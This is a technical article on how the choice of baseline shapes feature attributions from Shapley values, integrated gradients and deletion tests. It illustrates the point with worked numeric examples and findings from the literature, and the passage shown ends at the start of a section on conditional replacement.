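# Choosing baselines for Shapley values, integrated gradients and ablation tests of explanations

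## What a baseline is and the three places where one must be chosen

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Here a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one number. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and credit score and return an estimated probability of default. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels. An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output on one particular input. A bank can use attributions to give a rejected applicant reasons, and an engineer can use them to catch a model that relies on something it should ignore.

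Methods that divide an output among features measure each contribution against a baseline, which is a reference value, input or distribution that stands for a feature being absent. (Machine-learning papers also use "baseline" in an unrelated sense, to mean a simple rival method.) Anyone who works with attributions needs a baseline to compute Shapley values, to compute integrated gradients, and to run the deletion tests that check an attribution against the model. Many people choose one without knowing it because, as *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) points out, some methods fix the baseline inside their own algorithm.

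### Compared with what

Suppose a courier charges two dollars per kilometre and one dollar per parcel, so carrying three parcels over one kilometre costs five dollars. Compared with sending no parcels, the parcels contributed three of the five dollars. Compared with the two parcels a customer usually sends, they contributed one dollar. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because they use different ordinary cases for comparison.

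Mamalakis and colleagues call attribution "ill-defined" until someone states the baseline. They illustrate this with a weighted sum, where weight times value is a feature's correct contribution only if the baseline is zero. The need for a baseline therefore does not come from the complexity of neural networks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, discuss the baseline under the question "Compared to what?" and conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

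Everyday explanations work the same way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review by Miller, which found that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?" Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the example of grading software that awards a B+. A student who asks why probably wants a comparison with the work that got an A-, rather than with everything the class handed in.

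### Why nobody can simply leave the feature out

Most models cannot be run without one of their features to measure what it contributes, because a function of three numbers needs three numbers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, gives this reason for replacing the feature with something else. One could instead train a new model without the feature. Shapley regression values, an older technique, do this for every subset of the features, which takes $2^d$ models for $d$ features, or 1,024 for ten. The result then describes all of those models rather than the one that made the prediction.

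Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the value substituted for a missing input must itself be a legal input, so it can't be distinguished from a real measurement with the same value. For example, a black pixel may mark a missing part of the picture or be part of a black cat.

### The three uses

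Here $x$ is the input being explained, $x'$ is the baseline, $N$ is the set of all features and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features treated as present while the others are treated as absent, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output for that coalition. A feature's Shapley value is the average gain in output when it joins a coalition, taken over every order in which the features could join:

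$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The baseline enters the formula through $v$. In the simplest version, present features keep their values from $x$ and absent ones take theirs from $x'$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls this Baseline Shapley. Other versions draw the absent values from data.

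**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, sums the model's gradients (its local slopes with respect to each feature) along a straight line from baseline to input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

**The deletion test** checks an attribution that somebody has already computed. The tester replaces features in order of attribution, highest first, and watches the output. If $u_1,\dots,u_d$ is that order, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, write the score as

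$$\text{Deletion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x\text{ with features }u_1,\dots,u_i\text{ replaced}\big)$$

A fast drop gives a low score, which counts in the attribution's favour. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed this deletion test and its reverse, the insertion test, which adds features to an empty input and counts a fast rise as good. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines as how well an explanation captures the model's actual decision process. The baseline in these tests is the value that replaces the removed features. It doesn't affect the attribution itself, but it can determine whether the attribution passes, and the tester need not use the same baseline that produced the attribution.

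### Completeness: the baseline sets the total

Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley share a property called completeness (for Shapley values the usual name is efficiency). The attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

Shapley values sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ because, whatever order the features are added in, their gains take the output from $f(x')$, with every feature absent, to $f(x)$, with every feature present. Integrated gradients have the same sum by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The choice of $x'$ therefore fixes the total that either method divides among the features.

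The courier's tariff, $f=2x_1+x_2$ for $x_1$ kilometres and $x_2$ parcels, shows the effect of the baseline. The input $(1,3)$ gives 5. Baseline Shapley uses the output for each of the four coalitions, given here for two different baselines.

| Features present | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Output, baseline (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 4 |
| $x_2$ only | 3 | 3 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

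With baseline $(0,0)$, adding $x_1$ raises the output by 2 whether it is added before or after $x_2$, and adding $x_2$ raises it by 3. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and 3, which sum to the change in output from the baseline, $5-0$. With baseline $(0,2)$, adding $x_1$ still raises the output by 2, but adding $x_2$ raises it by only 1, so the values are 2 and 1, which sum to $5-2$. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions because the gradients are constant at 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the input's differences from the baseline gives $2\times1$ and $1\times3$ for the first baseline, and $2\times1$ and $1\times1$ for the second. For any linear model, both methods give each feature an attribution of weight times (input minus baseline).

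So the most important feature has changed from parcels to distance, although the model and the input are the same, and a deletion test would remove the features in the opposite order. Moving the baseline further reduces the attribution for parcels to zero at $(0,3)$ and to $-1$ at $(0,4)$.

In both methods, a feature that equals its baseline value gets no attribution, however much it matters to the model. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal. If a medical model is explained against a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero.

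The two methods can give different attributions when a model is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, again at the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each feature one half. Both satisfy completeness, which fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided between the features.

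Mamalakis and colleagues ran the comparison on a real network. The network takes a simulated map of one year's surface temperatures at 10,512 grid points and estimates the global mean temperature without natural year-to-year variation. For the simulated year 2022, it estimated 15.4°C, and they explained that output against four baselines.

| Baseline map | Output on baseline | Total to divide | Where the attributions were largest |
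|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | about 0°C | 15.4 | a broad band from 55°S to 55°N |
| average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| the year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | north Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific (negative) |

The Himalayas matter a great deal in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, but very little in explaining why the Earth is not at freezing point. With the baseline held fixed, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, gave almost identical maps. In this case the baseline made far more difference than the method, but the two methods may not agree as closely on larger models, because this network is small and the task is nearly linear.

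### Changing the question and changing the precision

Sturmfels and colleagues introduce the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user picks in advance. The baseline fits that definition, but it is a mistake to treat it like the hyperparameters that only affect how accurately a computer approximates the answer, because the baseline changes the answer itself.

Using more points to compute integrated gradients brings the estimate closer to a fixed answer, whereas moving the baseline changes the answer itself. Let $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At the input $x=2$ with baseline 0, the exact attribution is 1. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input, which gives 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300. With baseline 1, the attribution is 0 for every $m$, because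 the function is flat between 1 and 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the integrated gradients sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to compare the attributions' total with $f(x)-f(x')$ and add points if the two disagree. This check cannot detect an unsuitable baseline, because completeness holds for any baseline.

Sampling error also affects the precision of attributions. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a given hour by averaging Shapley values over baselines drawn from the data. With 100 baselines, the hour of day had an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1.

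They then changed the comparison group, using a model that scores loan applicants for risk of default. One rejected applicant had a score of 0.28. With all applications as the comparison group, whose average score was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases. The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error does not explain the difference. A rejected applicant presumably cares about the comparison with people who got the loan, and the comparison with all applicants would have suggested that income did not matter.

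A background sample, the set of data rows that supplies values for absent features, thus involves both kinds of decision. The number of rows affects precision, while the population they come from is part of the question being asked.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier, so that readers can treat the attributions as dividing the output itself, without considering the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues accept this for classification, where the classes already provide a contrast, but not for models that predict a quantity. The advice seems sound where a neutral input exists, since a black image plausibly shows nothing, but it is hard to define a neutral loan applicant.

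Some baselines also give comparisons that make little sense. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, explained a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system, first against the system's average state and then against an extreme one. They got markedly different explanations and called neither wrong, but warned that a variable may look important only because it is the furthest from the baseline. Merrick and Taly asked why a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year gave a well-educated person a low score. When they filled in absent features with uniformly random values, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and the other four features almost nothing. Like over 90% of the people in the data, this person had no capital gains. But a random draw is almost never exactly zero, so the method had compared the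 person with a population in which nearly everyone had investment profits. When they compared the person with real people from the data instead, capital gains received −0.03.

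## Candidate baselines and what each one assumes

Every baseline assumes something about what the model would receive if a feature were missing. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that "uninformative" can be judged relative to people, the data or the model. A black image looks empty to a person, an average row is unremarkable in a table, and some inputs produce no clear prediction from a model. A single input is rarely uninformative in all three senses.

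*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) classifies baseline methods in two ways. Static methods give every input the same baseline, while dynamic methods can give different inputs different baselines. Deterministic methods always produce the same baseline when rerun on the same input, while stochastic methods may not.

| Baseline | Static or dynamic | Deterministic or stochastic | What stands for an absent feature |
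|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | static | deterministic | a value somebody fixed in advance |
| Maximum distance | dynamic | deterministic | the value farthest from the present one |
| Blurred copy | dynamic | stochastic | an average over neighbouring features |
| Gaussian noise | dynamic | stochastic | the present value plus a random error |
| Uniform noise | dynamic | stochastic | any legal value, all equally likely |
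| Background sample | static | stochastic | values from randomly drawn training rows |
| Neutral point | static | deterministic | a value that puts the model on its decision threshold |

The entry for blurring fits tabular data better than images. Blurring an image with a fixed-width filter is deterministic, but the columns of a table have no natural neighbours, so Haug and colleagues blurred each row under 1,000 random orderings of the columns and averaged the results.

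A dynamic baseline changes with the input, so a lender cannot directly compare two applicants' attributions for income. A stochastic baseline is drawn at random, so the same applicant may get different reasons from one run to the next unless the lender fixes the random draw or averages over many draws.

### Zero and other constants

Zero is a suitable baseline when it means that the feature is absent. It can mislead for a feature like blood sugar, the example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, whether or not the patient's own reading is zero. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and estimates a risk of 0.9 at a reading of zero and 0.1 at a healthy reading, with everything else equal. Against a zero baseline, the healthy reading gets an attribution of −0.8, probably the largest in the explanation, but the doctor learns from it only that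 the patient doesn't have a fatal condition.

Categories cause a similar problem because tables often store them as numbers. If a column codes four occupations as 0, 1, 2 and 3, a baseline of 0 is one of those occupations. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, work through a linear model of height, weight and gender with a baseline of all zeros. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the codes are switched and the model is adjusted to give the same outputs, his gender gets −10, because the baseline is now a woman instead of a man.

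### What zero means after preprocessing

Most image classifiers do not receive raw pixel values. *Models and pre-trained weights*, a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch, instructs users to scale each colour channel to between 0 and 1, subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Both values come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers.

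| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Black becomes | White becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 |
| blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 |

After normalization, the value for black in the red channel is $(0-0.485)/0.229\approx-2.12$. An input of all zeros is therefore the mean colour, a slightly warm grey of about (124, 116, 104) on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so someone who passes zeros to the model intending a black baseline gets a grey one. In a picture of a killer whale, the black parts get no attribution against true black because they equal the baseline. Against zeros, they can get a lot, while grey water gets little.

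In tabular data, standardising the features can make a zero baseline reasonable. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, note that zero then equals the average, so a blood sugar value of zero means an average reading instead of a fatal one. Readers therefore learn very little from "We used a zero baseline" unless they also know how the data were preprocessed.

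### Moving the baseline together with the data

The units and zero point of a feature should not affect its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi list this requirement among their axioms as affine scale invariance. Let $T$ rescale and shift one feature, replacing $x_i$ by $cx_i+d$ with $c\neq0$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the axiom for an attribution method $A$ as

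$$A(x,\;x',\;f)=A\big(T(x),\;T(x'),\;f\circ T^{-1}\big)$$

where $f\circ T^{-1}$ is the model that converts the feature back to its old units and then applies $f$. The input, the baseline and the model all change together.

Suppose a model returns half the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. For an input of 68°F and a baseline of 50°F, the attribution is $0.5\times18=9$. In Celsius the same model is $0.9C+16$, the input is 20 and the baseline is 10, so the attribution is again $0.9\times10=9$. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is 34 in Fahrenheit and 18 in Celsius, because 0°F and 0°C are different temperatures.

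Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because multiplying a feature by $c$ multiplies its distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the slope by $c$, so the attribution stays the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proved this for Aumann-Shapley, the cost-sharing method that integrated gradients is based on. Baseline Shapley also satisfies the axiom, because each mixture of input and baseline values gives the same model output in either unit.

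Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed what happens when the baseline stays behind. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and compensated in the first layer. A unit with weights $w$ and constant term $b_1$ gets the new constant

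$$b_2=b_1-w^{T}m,\qquad m=(-1,\dots,-1)$$

so that $w^{T}(x+m)+b_2=w^{T}x+b_1$. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and outputs, and both classify 98.3% of digits correctly. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline nevertheless gave them different attributions. With a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, the attributions were identical. The cause is easy to see in the new encoding, where black is −1 and white is 0. The zero baseline had turned from a black image into a white one.

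The black baseline also failed under a more elaborate shift. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image, again compensating in the first layer, and the pattern appeared in the attributions. The same happened when they added a hand-drawn cat, faint enough to leave the digit visible.

They took the results as evidence that the methods are unreliable. The results seem to support a narrower conclusion better, because the experiment transforms the input and the model but not the baseline. Adding the same pattern $m$ to the baseline leaves $x-x'$ and every gradient along the path unchanged, so the attributions stay the same too. Tan confirmed this for a uniform shift but reported that shifting the baseline did not restore the explanation after a cross-shaped shift. The algebra does not require a uniform shift, so an implementation error is a more likely cause than an exception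 to the axiom.

This is still a practical concern because people often receive data that somebody else has already shifted. A stray cat is obvious in an image, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that nobody could spot its equivalent in audio or text. The safest approach is to choose the baseline in the original units and apply the same preprocessing to it as to the input.

### Averages, blurs and noise

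The training mean removes the dependence on coding, at least in linear models. If half the people in Chen and colleagues' example are men, the mean gender is 0.5 and a man's gender gets an attribution of −5 under either coding. But no person in the data has a gender of 0.5, and a non-linear model may give an arbitrary output for a value that never appeared in training. With more than two categories, the mean can be more misleading, because it may match the code of an unrelated category. If 1 stands for nurse, 2 for plumber and 3 for pilot, a data set with equal numbers of nurses and pilots has a mean of 2, the code for plumber.

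In images, the mean can be taken over the data set or over a part of the picture. LIME, which explains an output by fitting a simple model to partly masked copies of the input, fills each masked segment with that segment's own mean colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tried this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they masked every segment except one, the probability was still 77%, but with black as the fill it was 9%. The local mean removed little because the segments followed object outlines and their colours preserved the edges. A single fill colour hides those edges, but it assumes that the model does not associate the colour with any class.

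A blurred copy replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which people naturally see as missing detail. Blurring preserves broad shapes and colours, so this baseline assumes that the information lies in the detail. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that pixels similar to their neighbours may get too little attribution. A stronger blur removes more, leaving an image that is close to constant.

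Random noise avoids picking any one colour. Uniform noise assumes that all legal values are equally likely and that features are independent, which is why it gave nearly everyone investment profits in the income example. Gaussian noise, in the version that Haug and colleagues classify, is centred on the input. If the noise is weak, the baseline is nearly the same as the input, so the two outputs are close and by completeness the attributions sum to almost zero. If the noise is very strong and the values stay within the legal range, it approaches uniform noise. The strength of the noise therefore matters as much as the choice to use noise.

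The maximum-distance baseline sets each feature to the value farthest from its value in the input, so that every feature differs from its baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0 and a pixel of 0.2 becomes 1. This produces a harsh negative of the photograph that still shows the object's outline, which is a strange way to represent absence. For tabular data, Haug and colleagues instead use the farthest actual observation, which may be an outlier.

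Haug and colleagues compared six baselines on five tabular data sets, using four attribution methods. They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the model's performance fell. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and background-sample baselines did about equally well, and none was best everywhere. Uniform noise and maximum distance often failed to beat a random ordering. However, uniform noise was among the best baselines in a similar test on photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform values are a poor approximation of tabular data, which is plausible because many columns are mostly zeros or have a few enormous values. The good result for constants needs some care in interpretation because they had standardised the continuous columns, so a zero there was the training mean.

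### Real rows and generated fill-ins

A single training row is a possible input and gives the reader a concrete comparison, but the attributions depend on which row is chosen. In the linear example, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the baseline is a male row and −10 if it is a female row. Averaging the two attributions gives −5, the same as the mean baseline, but the two approaches agree in general only when the model is linear.

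A background sample assumes that the chosen population is the right comparison. Chen and colleagues advise drawing rows at random when there are many, and using clustering to cover the data better when there are few. Cluster centres are averages, so they can be unrealistic unless the user replaces each one with the nearest real row. Izzo and colleagues object that a background sample gives no control over the reference output. For example, if a bank rejects applicants above a risk of 0.3 but the sample's average risk is 0.14, the attributions explain the distance from 0.14 rather than from the bank's threshold.

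Inpainting instead uses a generative model to fill the gap with content that suits the rest of the picture. It assumes that a plausible filling carries no evidence. Picard and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails, in which a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow in the background. When the snow is masked, the inpainting model paints new snow, so the evidence remains. When the dog is masked, it paints snow there too, which adds evidence for the husky label. Inpainting suits a classifier that relies on the animal, but users usually run these tests to find out whether it does.

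### Baselines found from the model itself

Izzo and colleagues look for a baseline on the decision threshold because, they argue, the model doesn't help a decision-maker there. Many inputs lie on the threshold, so they restrict the search. For a single-layer model, they set each feature with a positive weight to its $p$-th quantile (the value below which a fraction $p$ of the data lies) and each feature with a negative weight to its $(1-p)$-th quantile. They then raise $p$ from 0 until the output reaches the threshold.

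Suppose a risk score is $0.5+0.02\,\text{debt}-0.005\,\text{income}$, with both in thousands of dollars, and the bank rejects anyone above 0.3. Debts are spread evenly from 0 to 40 and incomes from 20 to 100. The search sets debt to $40p$ and income to $100-80p$, which makes the score $1.2p$, and stops at $p=0.25$, where the score reaches the threshold. The baseline is therefore an applicant with a debt of 10 and an income of 80. An applicant with a debt of 20 and an income of 40 scores 0.7, and debt and income each account for 0.2 of the 0.4 by which the score exceeds the threshold, which is useful for a rejected applicant to know.

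The method sets features one at a time and ignores correlations, so the neutral applicant may be an unlikely person. If a network has several layers, the search splits it into many single-layer models, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. In the experiments, only the neutral baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero as features were replaced, but this was nearly guaranteed, since the baseline was built to have no confidence. When the models were retrained without the top-ranked features, the neutral baseline did best on credit card data, and a background sample did best on synthetic data.

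Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, define the best baseline as the one that makes the model simplest to describe. They break the output into effects of single features and of combinations of features, and learn the baseline values that leave the fewest strong effects. Their example is $f=w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$ at the input $(3,4)$, where the output is $w$. With the baseline $(2,3)$, the output is zero unless both features are present, so there is one joint effect and each feature gets $w/2$. With the baseline $(1,1)$, the outputs are:

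| Features present | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | $2w$ |
| $x_p$ only | 0 | $-2w$ |
| $x_q$ only | 0 | $-w$ |
| both | $w$ | $w$ |

The Shapley values are now $-w$ and $0$, which Ren and colleagues call incorrect. They are correct for a comparison with $(1,1)$, and wrong only if the simplest description of a model is also the true one. The method recovered at least 98% of the baseline values on 100 synthetic functions whose simplest description was known. This result supports the learning procedure more than the definition. The method also requires a lot of computation.

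Tan searches for the input that makes a classifier's probabilities most evenly spread, as measured by entropy. Among four networks trained on MNIST, this input was close to zero for two and far from zero for the other two, one of which Tan had deliberately shifted. Picard and colleagues optimise an image until the activations entering the model's last layer are zero. Their images for nine ImageNet models looked very different from one another, so an image that produces zero activations in one model may not do so in another.

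A model can give a neutral output even when the input contains evidence. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs can return 0.5 for a picture with both animals, as well as for one with neither.

### Leaving the feature out inside the model

Some architectures make a replacement value unnecessary. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patch tokens, so the user can drop the tokens for a masked region. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and can make LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Dropping tokens greatly reduced the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked images that transformers still classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped, but that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, assigns to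 plausible but wrong categories.

Dropping tokens assumes that the model behaves sensibly on a shorter input, and it can remove only whole patches. It doesn't work for convolutional networks or most models of tabular data, which need a value in every position.

### Checking the output on the baseline

The easiest way to check a baseline is to run the model on it. Picard and colleagues ran ResNet50V2, an ImageNet classifier, on eight common baselines, each as a complete image. It confidently assigned classes to most of them, even though people had chosen these images because they look empty to humans.

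With 1,000 classes, a model that had no evidence and no preference would give each class a probability of about 0.001. A baseline's output should be checked for every class, not only the one being explained. Suppose a grey image gets 0.001 for "goldfinch" and 0.6 for some other class. The attributions for "goldfinch" will correctly add up to nearly the whole output, and the baseline will seem neutral. But the path from baseline to input starts at an image the model assigns to another class, and some pixels may get credit only for suppressing that class.

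For a background sample, the user should check the spread of outputs as well as the average, because an average of 0.5 can come from rows that all score near 0 or 1. For a model that predicts a quantity, the user should instead check whether the baseline output is a number worth comparing with, as 14.1°C was for the late nineteenth century. Running a few partly masked inputs also helps, since Shapley values and deletion tests mostly use those. This would catch failures like Sokol and Flach's dog image, which still scored 77% with all but one segment masked.

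## Shapley values: how absent features are replaced

The Shapley formula, a weighted sum over coalitions, is easier to follow in an equivalent form, as a plain average over the orders in which the features could join. Let $P_\pi(i)$ be the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. With $n$ features,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

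Two features have two possible orders, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out the Shapley value for three features. A feature's gain has weight 1/3 when it joins first or last. When it joins second, its gain has weight 1/6 for each of the two features that could have joined before it.

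People agree on this arithmetic but disagree about how to define $v(S)$, the output when some input values are missing. There are three common rules. In the table, $x_S$ is the values of the present features, $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, and $K$ is the number of replacement rows.

| Rule | $v(S)$ | Model calls for one input | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fixed baseline $x'$ | $f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$ | $2^n$ | Baseline Shapley, single reference |
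| marginal replacement | $\frac1K\sum_k f(x_S,\,x^{k}_{\bar S})$ | $K\times2^n$ | interventional, off-manifold, random baseline |
| conditional replacement | $\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | up to $K\times2^n$, plus the cost of estimating the distribution | observational, on-manifold |

### One fixed baseline input

Computing Baseline Shapley exactly requires running the model on one input for each of the $2^n$ coalitions and averaging the gains. Ten features take 1,024 calls and thirty take more than a billion, so larger problems require sampling the coalitions.

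Many people justify Shapley values with Shapley's theorem that only one way of dividing a payoff is complete and linear, treats interchangeable players equally, and gives nothing to players who never add anything. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem takes $v$ as given. Each rule for absent features produces a different $v$ with its own Shapley values, so the theorem doesn't determine which rule to use.

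They prove a result about the model itself instead. Apart from some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only complete attribution method that satisfies all of the following:

- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Dummy.** A feature that the model does not use gets zero.
- **Affine scale invariance.** The units and zero point of a feature do not matter.
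- **Demand monotonicity.** If the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that the model treats interchangeably get equal attributions if their values are equal and their baseline values are equal.

If a proportionality condition takes the place of demand monotonicity, the only method left is integrated gradients.

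The proof reduces attribution to a problem economists had already solved: how to share a cost among people with different demands. Affine scale invariance lets one shift and flip features so that the baseline is zero and the input has no negative values. Linearity lets one write the model as the difference of two functions that never decrease. Each of these functions defines a cost-sharing problem, for which an earlier theorem shows that only one method meets the conditions.

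The theorem holds for any baseline, so it does not help anybody choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. This baseline is useful for the applicant but unsuitable for an auditor, because age would get zero even if the model penalised older people heavily.

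### A background sample with marginal replacement

Often no single baseline stands out, so SHAP users usually draw a background sample of $K$ rows from the training data. For each coalition $S$, they combine $x$ with each row in turn, taking the present features' values from $x$ and the absent features' values from the row. The model's average output on these $K$ inputs is $v(S)$. Running Baseline Shapley with each row as the baseline and averaging the $K$ results gives the same attributions. They sum to the model's output on $x$ minus its average output on the background sample.

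The number of model calls grows quickly. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 predictions of a credit model with ten features, which have 1,024 subsets, using 100 background rows. This required $9{,}000\times1{,}024\times100$, or about 920 million, model calls and took around 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S processor.

Kernel SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed for arbitrary models, saves calls by sampling coalitions. As Aas and colleagues explain, it uses the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a weighted regression on the coalitions' outputs, in which a coalition of $s$ features out of $n$ has the weight

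$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a coalition of one a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five a weight of about 0.0014. Most coalitions therefore hardly affect the answer, and Kernel SHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weights. Sampling fewer coalitions makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

Averaging the results from many baselines can give a different answer from using the average of those baselines as a single baseline. Suppose the model is $f=x_1x_2$, the input is $(1,1)$, and the data consist of two equally likely rows, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The mean row is $(0.5,0.5)$.

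| Features present | Output, both rows as background sample | Output, mean row as the one baseline |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **attribution of each feature** | **0.25** | **0.375** |

With the background sample, a feature adds 0 to the model's output when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, so its attribution is 0.25. With the mean row, $(0.5,0.5)$, which resembles no row in the data, it adds 0.25 when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, so its attribution is 0.375. The attributions total 0.5 with the background sample and 0.75 with the mean row because the model's average output on the two rows is 0.5, whereas its output on the mean row is 0.25.

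All the absent values in one input should come from the same row. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example with this product, drawing each column separately makes $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ as common as the two real rows, so the average output drops to 0.25 and each feature gets 0.375 again. Marginal replacement thus ignores the link between the present and absent features but, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes, it keeps the links among the absent features.

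### Conditional replacement

Suppose a table contains a person's age and years of work experience. If age is present with a value of 20 and experience is absent, marginal replacement may fill in 35 years of experience. Conditional replacement draws only values that are plausible for a 20-year-old.

Aas and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that $v(S)$ should be close to $f(x)$ when only the features in $S$ are known, and that the conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Lundberg and Lee also defined SHAP values with this average, but then assumed that features are independent, which turns conditional replacement into marginal replacement and makes the average much easier to compute. Aas and colleagues warn that this assumption can give very wrong explanations when features are correlated, even if the model is linear.

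The conditional distribution is rarely known, so one has to estimate it, and there are several ways to do so.

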